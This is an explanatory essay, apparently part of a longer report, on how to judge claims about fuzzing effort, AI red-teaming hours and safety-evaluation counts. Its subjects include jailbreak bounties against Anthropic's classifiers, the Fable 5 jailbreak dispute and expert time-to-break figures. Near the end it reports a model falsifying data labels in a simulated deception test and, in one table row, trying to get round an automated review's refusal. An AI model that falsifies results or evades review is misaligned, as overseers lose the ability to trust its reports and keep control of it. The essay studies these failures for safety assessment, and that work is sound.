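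Theory and practice also differ in what is counted. The inequality holds because bugs count as species, but a tester who has found no bugs can count only branches. Some bugs appear only when the program runs code it has already run, but with unusual values. In a study by Wei and colleagues, which Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman cite, more than half the bugs appeared in the last two-thirds of the campaign, while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%.

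### Estimates that are too low and too high

The Good-Turing formula assumes that the fuzzer draws every input from the same distribution. This is true of a blackbox fuzzer but not of a greybox one, which changes its behaviour whenever it adds a file to the corpus. Böhme (2018) fuzzed six programs with AFL for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates were still reasonably accurate. But Böhme and Liyanage (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially underestimate the true risk in a greybox campaign, so an engineer who relied on them might stop a campaign that should have run orders of magnitude longer.

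The `parse` example shows the reason, which they call adaptive bias. At the start, no single change can produce FUZZ, so the chance that the next input crashes the program is zero. Once the corpus contains a file starting with FUZ, the chance is 1 in 1,024. Because the chance rises during the campaign, an estimate based on all the inputs so far gives too much weight to the period when the fuzzer was less likely to find the bug.

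Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, found an error in the opposite direction. They first examined blackbox fuzzing, where adaptive bias can't arise, and the Good-Turing estimate was usually too high. Fuzzing tends to reach new branches in groups, because an input that enters a rarely used function will run many of that function's branches for the first time. In the example with a million inputs, a single input might have reached all 12 rare branches. Only that input would then be a discovery, and the right estimate would be 1 in a million instead of 12 in a million.

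In an artificial example from the paper, the 100th input enters a part of the program where each run passes through about 1,000 new points. The number of points seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the formula gives a probability of 10.21, even though a probability can't exceed 1.

Their remedy is to count the inputs that reach at least one branch seen only once, rather than the branches themselves. They tested it by fuzzing eight widely used programs, making a prediction from the first half of each run and checking it against the second. In one 24-hour run on FreeType, which draws fonts, 59 inputs accounted for all 425 branches seen only once. In an equally long continuation, 58 inputs reached something new.

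The difference matters to a tester who wants to stop at a given discovery probability. The table shows average times in minutes.

| Program | Stop when the chance is | Correct time | Good-Turing | Lee and Böhme's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite | 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 356 | 7 |
| FreeType | 1 in 10,000 | 93 | 355 | 92 |
| libxml2 | 1 in 10,000 | 444 | 673 | 468 |
| zlib | 1 in 10 million | 241 | 693 | 551 |

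Even the improved estimate predicts bugs poorly. On four programs with known bugs, it overstated the chance of finding a bug by a factor of roughly 40 to 350, because most new code that a fuzzer reaches contains no bug. The Good-Turing estimate overstated it by a factor of up to about 3,600. These overestimates waste computing time but do not make a program look safer than it is.

Lee and Böhme compared estimators that try to correct for adaptive bias in greybox fuzzing. One, from the 2021 work, uses only the inputs since the fuzzer last added a file to its corpus. It underestimated the discovery probability by a factor of about 2,600 on average. Another, which makes a separate estimate for each file in the corpus, overestimated it by a factor of about 70, and counting inputs instead of branches reduced this to about 33.

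The two papers therefore don't contradict each other. Grouped branches raise the estimate in any campaign, and adaptive bias lowers it in a greybox one. Most published fuzzing is greybox, so a plain Good-Turing figure quoted by a developer may be far too low. Of the corrected estimates, only those made separately for each file in the corpus err on the safe side, and on average they are too high by a factor of 10 to 100.

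### The cost of the next bug

Doubling fuzzing time less than doubles the number of bugs found. Böhme and Falk measured how discoveries grow with effort, using almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new bugs, so the number of machines needed grows exponentially with the number of additional bugs. The same pattern held for newly covered branches.

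In their hypothetical example, Google's fuzzers, running on 25,000 machines, have stopped finding bugs. The company runs them on 100 times as many machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines, another hundredfold increase, to find up to five more in a month.

As a simplified example, suppose a program has one bug that the fuzzer triggers once in 1,000 inputs, another that it triggers once in 10,000, another once in 100,000, and so on. Each bug takes about ten times as long to find as the one before. If a fuzzer has been running for a year, the next bug will probably take most of a decade to find.

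Finding a known bug again is much easier than finding a new one, because doubling the number of machines halves the time it takes. This is a reason to fix bugs promptly, since anyone who runs the same public fuzzer on enough machines can expect to find them quickly.

Böhme and Falk estimated the effect of adding machines from records of ordinary campaigns, without running the larger groups. They divided the recorded times by the number of machines, so an event four hours into a campaign counted as happening after one hour on four machines. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly, which makes extra machines look more useful than they are. Most of the campaigns lasted six hours, a few lasted 96 hours, and they fuzzed one program for 90 days. Applying the result to years of fuzzing is an extrapolation, though it agrees with the slowdown that Littlewood and Strigini described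 for other kinds of testing.

Coverage growth also slows in a regular way. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues found that the rate of new coverage falls in an approximately straight line when plotted against the number of inputs on logarithmic scales. A tester can extend the line to predict how much coverage a longer campaign would add. On four of five programs, these predictions had less than a tenth of the error of the best existing method.

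Doubling fuzzing time from 10,000 to 20,000 hours should therefore reveal about as many new bugs as doubling it from 10 to 20 hours did, if the fuzzer, targets and oracle stay the same. A developer with 10,000 hours to spend would often learn more by writing a new target or a better assertion.

### Coverage as a guide to the bugs that a fuzzer finds

Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman tested whether fuzzers that cover more code also find more bugs. They ran each of ten fuzzers on 24 programs 20 times, for 23 hours each time, which took about 13 years of processor time in total. All the bugs were real, unlike the artificial mutants that many studies of test suites rely on.

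Coverage and bugs found rose together, with an average correlation of 0.91, partly because both totals can only grow as a campaign goes on. Coverage was a weaker guide to which fuzzer was better. The ranking of the ten fuzzers by coverage had a correlation of only about 0.5 with their ranking by bugs found. For pairs of fuzzers that differed clearly on both measures, coverage and bugs found usually gave opposite rankings on 10% to 20% of the programs.

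A follow-up paper, *In Bugs We Trust* (Madadi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), suggests that bug counts cause much of the problem. The researchers repeatedly split the programs into two random halves and ranked the fuzzers separately on each half, using the earlier data from Google's FuzzBench platform and new data from Magma, a collection of old bugs put back into current programs. The table shows how closely the rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement.

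| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| By bugs | By bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| By coverage | By coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| By coverage | By bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, the number of bugs a fuzzer found in one set of programs was a poor predictor of how many it would find in another, and coverage was a better one. Bugs are rare, so a fuzzer's bug count depends heavily on which programs are in the sample.

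Coverage is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing a fuzzer. If one fuzzer finds nine bugs and another finds six, that is only weak evidence that the first is better. Neither study shows how many bugs remain in a program at a given level of coverage. In the 2022 data, fuzzers reached most of the branches they would reach within the first 15 minutes, partly because the seed files already covered them, but they kept finding bugs for the rest of the day.

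### Defects that survived long fuzzing

Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman chose 24 programs at random from versions in OSS-Fuzz known to have unusually many bugs. Ten fuzzers ran on each program for a combined total of about 4,600 hours. In seven of the programs, they found few or no bugs. (The paper states in one place that no fuzzer found a bug in these seven and in another that at most two of the ten did.) A developer who had run the same campaigns on one of those seven could have reported about 4,600 hours of fuzzing with few or no crashes.

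The best-known recent case involves FFmpeg, a library that decodes video in browsers, phones and streaming services. Google (2014) described fuzzing it continuously for two years, at first on about 500 processor cores and later on 2,000, for a total of between 1,000 and 4,000 years of processor time. The fuzzing led to more than a thousand fixes. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (April 2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic's model had found a flaw that had been in FFmpeg since 2010, throughout Google's campaign.

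The flaw is in the decoder for H.264, a very common video format. H.264 divides each frame into slices, and the decoder keeps a table of which slice each block of pixels belongs to. Table entries can't go above 65,535, and the decoder uses that value to mark positions that have no slice yet. The counter that numbers the slices has no such limit. If a frame has enough slices, a real slice gets the reserved number, and the decoder treats an empty position as part of the picture and writes outside its memory.

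Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, so the mismatch never matters, and a fuzzer starting from ordinary videos has almost no way to find it. Decoding any normal file runs the code in question, so coverage reports mark it as tested. A frame with 11 slices generally reaches no branch that a frame with ten did not, so coverage gives the fuzzer no guidance towards a frame with more than 65,000. AddressSanitizer would have caught the error if any fuzzer had produced such a frame. In Anthropic's set-up, the model instead reads the source code, guesses what might be wrong and runs the program to check.

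Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement published the same day, added that automated testing tools had hit the faulty line "five million times without ever catching the problem". Newspapers and websites repeated the number widely. There is good evidence that the flaw was real, because PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that FFmpeg thanked Anthropic for sending working patches. The five million figure is harder to assess because the announcement does not identify the line, the tools or the period, and the technical account by Carlini and colleagues does not mention it.

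Five million is also less impressive than it sounds. A frame of full high-definition video has 8,160 of the blocks that the table tracks. If the line runs once per block, a decoder would run it five million times in about 610 frames, or less than half a minute of video. Google's campaign alone must have run the decoder's common code far more often than that. How often a line has run is a poor measure of testing when every run uses similar values.

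Carlini and colleagues do not consider the flaw critical and think it would be hard to turn into a working attack. They also say that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it, which is less certain because someone might have found it earlier and kept quiet.

In the same work, Anthropic ran several models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 OSS-Fuzz repositories. Claude Opus 4.6 produced about 250 crashes in the two mildest categories. Mythos Preview produced 595, and in ten other cases it took full control of a fully patched program. Carlini and colleagues do not say how many of the milder crashes were new, so the 595 is not a count of bugs that fuzzing missed. But the ten serious cases show that software in OSS-Fuzz can still have severe defects.

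If one AI model found no flaws, that would not show that the code is free of them either. Anthropic spent about $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg and found other vulnerabilities. Later in the year, according to Daily Security Review's *AI Agent Finds 21 FFmpeg Zero-Days Including Unauthenticated RCE*, the company depthfirst found 21 flaws in FFmpeg for about $1,000. Some of these may be flaws that Anthropic had already reported privately. Still, each change of method seems to have uncovered defects that the previous method had missed and would have been slow to find even with more hours.

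### Fuzz targets written by AI

Writing a good target requires knowing how other programs should call a library, so many functions have no target. Language models can now write targets in bulk. Google reported in November 2024 that AI-written and AI-improved targets in OSS-Fuzz had reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 projects and had exposed 26 new vulnerabilities. One, in OpenSSL, had probably been there for two decades, and Google thought the existing human-written targets could not have found it.

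This fits the pattern of diminishing returns. The existing targets had already made most of their easy discoveries, while a new target makes discoveries quickly at first. The new lines come to about 1,400 per project, a small part of most of these programs, so the 26 vulnerabilities don't indicate that the search is nearly complete.

The number of AI-written targets is as weak a measure as the number of AI-written tests. A target may compile and run for months while the library rejects every input at the first check. It may also crash because it calls the library incorrectly, giving the maintainers false alarms. For a function like `may_write`, a model working only from the code might write a target without an assertion, or one whose assertion repeats the code's mistaken comparison. A reviewer should ask how many lines each new target reaches that the old ones did not, and who decided what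 its oracle should check.

### Reading a fuzzing claim

Suppose a developer writes, "The sandbox for our agents has 40 fuzz targets, 85% coverage, 100,000 hours of fuzzing and no open crashes." The hours average 2,500 per target, but the target for the permission check may have had only 20 hours. A reviewer should ask for the hours and coverage of each target, starting with the code that enforces limits.

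"No open crashes" means that the developers have closed every report, perhaps after fixing dozens of bugs last month. The dates of recent discoveries are more informative. More of the same fuzzing is unlikely to find much if the fuzzer found its last bug two years ago and its last new branch a year ago, but if it found a new branch this morning, the search is unfinished. Most of the 100,000 hours may predate the current version of the code. The saved corpus carries over to a new version, but the fuzzer has had only the hours since the last change to explore what that change introduced.

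The most direct check is to put an old bug back, as Magma does, and see whether the fuzzer finds it. For the sandbox, the developer could restore a permission bug the team fixed last year, remove any corpus files that already trigger it, and run the relevant target for a day. If the fuzzer reports nothing, then 100,000 hours without an open crash are weak evidence that the sandbox is free of permission bugs, and the reviewer can look at the oracle next.

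## Judging red teaming by hours, people and attempts

A thousand hours of fuzzing is a fairly definite amount of work because a machine generates inputs at a roughly constant rate, but a thousand hours of red teaming could mean ten specialists working full-time for two and a half weeks or a thousand hobbyists trying for an hour each. Both groups might report no universal jailbreak, but only the specialists' result would be good evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

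### What a total of hours leaves out

The hours are usually estimates. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimate of 4,720 hours for an early Anthropic bug bounty, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers counted the periods in which each participant used the system, then adjusted the total using hours that participants reported themselves. They warn that these self-reports may have made the figure too high. Usage logs also miss time spent thinking away from the keyboard, and a script left running overnight would look like hours of human work.

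Anthropic invited 405 people, but only about 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the safeguards blocked them at least three times. The hours come to about 26 per active person. This average matters because hours from different people don't simply add up. Against one later version of the safeguards, one person needed 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak. If a break takes a skilled person that long, a thousand people who each give up after ten hours may well find nothing in 10,000 hours. They would do better by sharing notes, but then the whole campaign would count as one trial.

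Testers' skill also makes a large difference. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had an outside partner send it single harmful hacking requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. None of the requests got a harmful answer, but testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), who develop their own attacks, got past the safeguards on single questions within hours.

Access also varies. Participants in the early bounty knew in outline how the safeguards worked, and after a first submission they learned which of their answers had passed. A criminal could learn whether the answers were right only by following the model's instructions. Attackers can download open-weight models and disable many of their defences. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, Davies says these models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

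Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour. Participants earned the reward for an answer once it had half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, so they had little reason to push further. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

They also had to choose the ten questions that the bounty asked for answers to. The hardest was answered in only four reports, and the easiest in more than 30. If all ten had been as easy as the easiest one, the same people working the same hours might have reported a very different result.

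A count of attempts is also a weak measure, because many attempts would fail against any system. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random sample of the bounty's prompts on a model without safeguards, and only about 16% drew a harmful enough answer. They suspect the figure was low because participants had reworded the questions so heavily that their meaning changed. The model's ordinary refusal training lowered the figure to 14%, and the extra safeguards lowered it to 0.5%. This comparison is much more informative than the number of attempts the safeguards blocked, since about 84% of the prompts would have failed without any defence.

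### The campaigns against Anthropic's classifiers

The safeguards in that bounty were constitutional classifiers, separate models that check a conversation and block dangerous help, mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates training examples for them from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. Red teamers have attacked several versions of the classifiers, and the published results show how much a total of hours can leave out.

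None of the 113 reports on the first prototype contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions across all their reports. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it easier to defend but too restrictive for Anthropic to release.

One report appeared to answer everything. Anthropic traced it to the software around the classifier, which let through up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had flagged an answer. The company did not count this as a failure of the classifier, which is reasonable for research on classifiers, but an attacker would still have had the answers.

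In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week. An update to its announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours and sent more than 300,000 messages. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

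If the effort was spread evenly over the week, the campaign had reached about 2,600 hours by the end of the fifth day. If it had stopped then, Anthropic could truthfully have reported 2,600 hours without a universal jailbreak. The company announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on the third day, so the money, as well as the extra time, may have contributed to the late successes.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four later systems. The oldest design checks questions and answers separately. The "exchange" version reads each answer together with its question. The two-stage version screens all traffic with a lightweight classifier and passes suspicious conversations to a stronger one. The production version replaces the lightweight classifier with an activation probe like Fable 5's. A jailbreak was high-risk if it drew sufficiently detailed answers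 to more than five of eight questions, and the last column counts jailbreaks that drew answers to all eight.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | All eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The production version had the lowest rate, after an estimated 1,736 hours of red teaming, but that rate comes from a single jailbreak. If jailbreaks are found at random, a system as weak as the oldest one would yield an average of 3.7 in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. A system as weak as the two-stage version would yield one or none about 48% of the time, so the table is almost no evidence that the production version is stronger than the two-stage version.

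The three newer versions together provide better evidence. Participants found eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the oldest version's rate. The comparison is still imperfect because Anthropic changed the bounty before testing the last two versions. It replaced half the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. It also gave participants sample questions with grading criteria. Smaller rewards for partial success could lower the number of high-risk reports even if the classifiers hadn't improved, while the extra help could raise it.

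The 1,736 hours alone also don't show that the production version is better than the one the public broke in 2025. If testers find a universal jailbreak in that version once every 3,700 hours on average, a second campaign of 1,736 hours against it would find none about 63% of the time.

Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. So the 569,000 bounty attempts had missed weaknesses, and the production version faced only about a third as many attempts. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of human effort are a poor guide to how a system will fare against attackers who can automate the search for jailbreaks.

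### What counts as a success

All these results depend on what the testers count as a success. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic's first bounty was only for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. He thought a jailbreak that worked on just some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

Anthropic set the high bar because a dangerous project has many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on their most successful participant. At each step, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer and otherwise gets partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers at every step of a ten-step project is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

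That argument is reasonable for novices. But an attacker with relevant training might need help with only two of the ten steps, and would get detailed answers to both 36% of the time. The model also treats the steps as independent and equally hard, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Willison's objection is therefore strongest when the likely attackers already know a good deal. A developer can address it by also publishing partial successes, as Sharma and colleagues did.

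"Universal" does not have a fixed meaning either. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's comparison of four models, calls an attack universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The one high-risk jailbreak of Anthropic's production version got answers to six or seven of the eight questions. If it was seven, an attack with the same success rate would be universal by FAR.AI's rule but not by Anthropic's.

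Grading can raise or lower the measured result. In the first bounty, the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the scoring system rather than the classifiers, so some of the partial successes were probably less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. In the public test, an automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question. Anthropic found that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if graded again. With only four successes in a week, even that small share could affect the result, and the company regraded the work of the two people who had stopped one question short.

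### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The 1,000-hour bounty had produced no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic thought ruling them out was probably impossible. It said it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to find that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. The system card called breaking the hacking safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

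The bounty alone is weak evidence for that judgement. If testers found universal jailbreaks at a rate of one per 3,700 hours, as in the 2025 public test of the classifiers, they would still find none in 1,000 hours about 76% of the time. The card's judgement depends more on the outside specialists, whose results were mixed.

Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and said that Fable 5's safety layer had been broken. The topics included hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that the outputs that did come from Fable 5 contained only general information already in public sources. It also said that a wider review of recent use had found no sign of anyone getting past the safeguards to produce dangerous content. Readers can't check that review, and if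 it relied on the same classifiers, it could have missed whatever they missed.

A more serious challenge came from Amazon, whose researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

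In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak. It said that red teamers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. But according to a Washington Examiner report relayed by Gadget Review, White House officials wanted Anthropic itself to test its models, patch jailbreaks and tell the government about them, because the government could not staff a permanent search across every commercial product.

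The thousands of hours did not settle this dispute, because they provided evidence about universal jailbreaks and the government was worried about a narrow one. The relevant evidence for the narrow jailbreak was what it added to an attacker's abilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

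This is good evidence that the particular output in Amazon's report gave attackers little. It does not show how far a skilled person could have taken the same method with a harder target. Anthropic's explanation is that the method reached only into a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* noted that the models came back with further restrictions. A new classifier blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic said the few remaining cases might reveal information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies to one known method, so it is weak evidence about unreported ones. Anthropic also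 said that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. After the redeployment, Anthropic published a draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four points and adds up the scores:

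- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works on
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain it

The total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise the level, for instance if the problem has no quick fix, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

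Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Judging by Anthropic's account, the finding in the Amazon report would presumably be CJS-0 as well.

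With such a scale, a developer could report how many jailbreaks a campaign found at each level, which would be far more useful than reporting that it found no universal jailbreak. Effort also has a clear role in the scale, because a technique that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for discoverability.

The weak point is the comparison used to judge capability gain. A zero for capability gain ends the scoring, so the result depends heavily on which other models and tools the assessor tries, and how hard the assessor tries to get the same result from them. A developer scoring jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in finding that other models can do the same. Outside assessors, or at least published comparisons, would make the scores easier to trust.

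### Time to a first break

AISI measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. This is more informative than total hours because the measurement ends at a definite event. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. The table combines the report's figures with those from Davies's talk and a 2026 test of GPT-5.5.

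| System | Type of request | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two models released six months apart | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| Example in Davies's talk | Biological misuse | 5 hours |
| Same example | Other harmful content | 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 | Hacking | 6 hours |

The 10-minute break of the earlier model used a weakness that was already public, while the later model required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. The differences between types of request are as striking as those between models, because companies have put more effort into guarding against some types than others. A developer that quotes hours of testing against biological misuse has therefore given little evidence about how its model handles other types of request.

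More capable models were not reliably harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, and the benchmark scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Higher benchmark scores are therefore no reason to assume that a new model's safeguards have improved.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI broke them, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. The six hours therefore apply to safeguards that OpenAI later changed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied, including in long agent tasks, which makes it much more serious than a jailbreak that works only on single questions.

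A single time is also partly luck. Suppose, as a rough model, that testers have the same chance of success in every hour. If two systems are equally strong, the chance that the second takes at least k times as long as the first is

1 / (1 + k)

A third of the time, one system will therefore appear to last at least twice as long as another that is equally strong. The 42-fold difference between 10 minutes and seven hours would arise by chance only about 2% of the time, so AISI's finding of progress is convincing. A difference between five and six hours would be weak evidence. Testers also learn from each system they break, so they may break a later model faster simply because they have had more practice.

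### Discovery curves and attacker budgets

A discovery curve plots the number of different jailbreaks found against the effort so far. As with fuzzing, a long flat stretch suggests that more of the same effort will add little. In Anthropic's public test, all the full successes came in the last two of the seven days. The curve was still rising when the test ended, and nobody knows how many more successes a longer test would have found.

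For deciding whether to release a model, it is more useful to plot how often an attacker succeeds with a given budget of attempts, time or money. Anthropic ran this kind of evaluation on Fable 5, giving an automated attacker up to 400 turns to complete a short hacking task. The attacker could restart or go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than earlier Claude models, but most of the tasks were simple and unlike real attacks.

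The reason to publish a whole curve is that systems can change places along it. Here are two invented systems:

| Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeed on system P | Attacks that succeed on system Q |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 1% |
| 100 | 6% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 60% |

Q looks five times as safe in a test that allows 10 attempts. P has a few weak spots that attackers find immediately, but it resists attacks elsewhere. Q's defenses fail gradually as attackers keep trying. A company worried about casual misuse might prefer Q, but one worried about persistent criminals should choose P.

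A success rate for one number of attempts isn't enough to distinguish these patterns. Gray Swan estimated that at least one of 15 prompt injections would succeed against GPT-6 Astra in 8.5% of cases. If every attempt in every case had the same chance of success, the figure for 100 attempts would be about 45%. If instead 8.5% of cases were easy and the rest impossible, it would still be 8.5%.

### The cost of a break

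Measuring an attacker's budget in money makes it easy to compare with what the attacker stands to gain. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their components, built a toolkit that recombines them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against the four models. The leaderboard's prices are what an attacker using that toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

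An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested cost $58 to find, and one that worked only for hacking cost $24. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. FAR.AI estimates that finding such an attack on them in this way would probably cost more than $14,000, at least 240 times the $58 for Grok 4.5. A gap that large is hard to explain by chance or by details of the method, and it shows that some developers have left out defences that others already use.

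The $14,000 is a lower limit, and it assumes an attacker with little expertise who relies on FAR.AI's toolkit. Skilled attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some of the models. AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, would cost far less than $14,000 at ordinary rates for a security specialist. The two tests used different models, tasks and definitions of success, but the difference in cost is still a reason not to treat FAR.AI's figure as the price for every attacker.

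Finding a jailbreak can also cost far more than using one. If somebody spends $20,000 finding a jailbreak and posts it online, the next attacker pays almost nothing until the developer blocks it. The high cost of finding a jailbreak therefore protects users only if the developer can quickly detect and block jailbreaks that become public.

### Equal hours, different conclusions

Suppose two companies each report 1,000 hours of red teaming without finding a universal jailbreak. The first recruited 200 hobbyists for five hours each, and the second hired ten specialists for 100 hours each. Each person worked independently. The percentages below are invented, and "unsafe" and "acceptable" describe how easily the system breaks.

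| | Hobbyists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Total hours | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that one person breaks an unsafe system | 0.1% | 20% |
| Chance that one person breaks an acceptable system | 0.01% | 2% |
| Chance that the group breaks an unsafe system | 18% | 89% |
| Chance that the group breaks an acceptable system | 2% | 18% |

The hobbyists would find nothing 82% of the time if the system were unsafe and 98% of the time if it were acceptable. Their clean result therefore lowers the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of only about 1.2 (0.98/0.82), while the specialists' result lowers them by a factor of 7.6. A reader who began at even odds should still see a 46% chance that the first company's system is unsafe, compared with 12% for the second.

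If somebody does break the system, the hobbyists' result is instead the stronger evidence. A break by the hobbyists raises the odds that the system is unsafe about ninefold, compared with about fivefold for the specialists, because specialists sometimes break acceptable systems too.

The specialists' advantage shrinks if they think alike. If the ten share so many ideas that they are equivalent to only three independent people, their clean result lowers the odds by a factor of about 1.8. More hours from the same people would then help less than adding someone with a different approach.

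Anthropic could replace the invented percentages with real ones by using its two-stage classifier as a positive control, since outside experts found universal jailbreaks for it and bounty participants did not. If a new team spent 1,000 hours on the classifier without finding any of those jailbreaks, then the same team finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 hours on a newer system would be weak evidence that the newer system has none.

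## Judging a count of evaluations and prompts

A fixed set of prompts is easier to repeat than a red-teaming campaign, because a developer can run the same prompts on each new model and compare the scores. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations that somebody built. Announcements often reduce such a set to one total, like 120,000 responses. The same total can support very different claims, because it might come from 40 evaluations with 300 prompts each and ten responses to every prompt, or from a single evaluation with 1,200 prompts and 100 responses to each.

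### Prompts, samples, evaluations and scenarios

A sample is one response to a prompt. A model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. A developer with a larger budget can add samples, prompts, whole evaluations or new kinds of scenario.

| Addition | What it helps to estimate | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
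| More prompts of the same kind | The failure rate on that kind of request | Other kinds of request |
| More samples per prompt | How often one prompt fails when someone repeats it | Prompts that nobody wrote |
| More evaluations | Other behaviours, or the same behaviour under another scoring rule | Behaviours that none of them score |
| More kinds of scenario | Whether good behaviour carries over to new circumstances | Rare failures within each scenario |

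The number of samples matters most when failures are rare. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. OpenAI's system card reports that Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

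Apollo then changed the prompts to explain the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at the original rate. Apollo could not have learned that the explanation made such a large difference by repeating the original prompts.

The same card shows how much results vary between scenarios. In each row of this table, a lower figure is better.

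| Unwanted behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a refusal by Auto-review | 5% | 0% |
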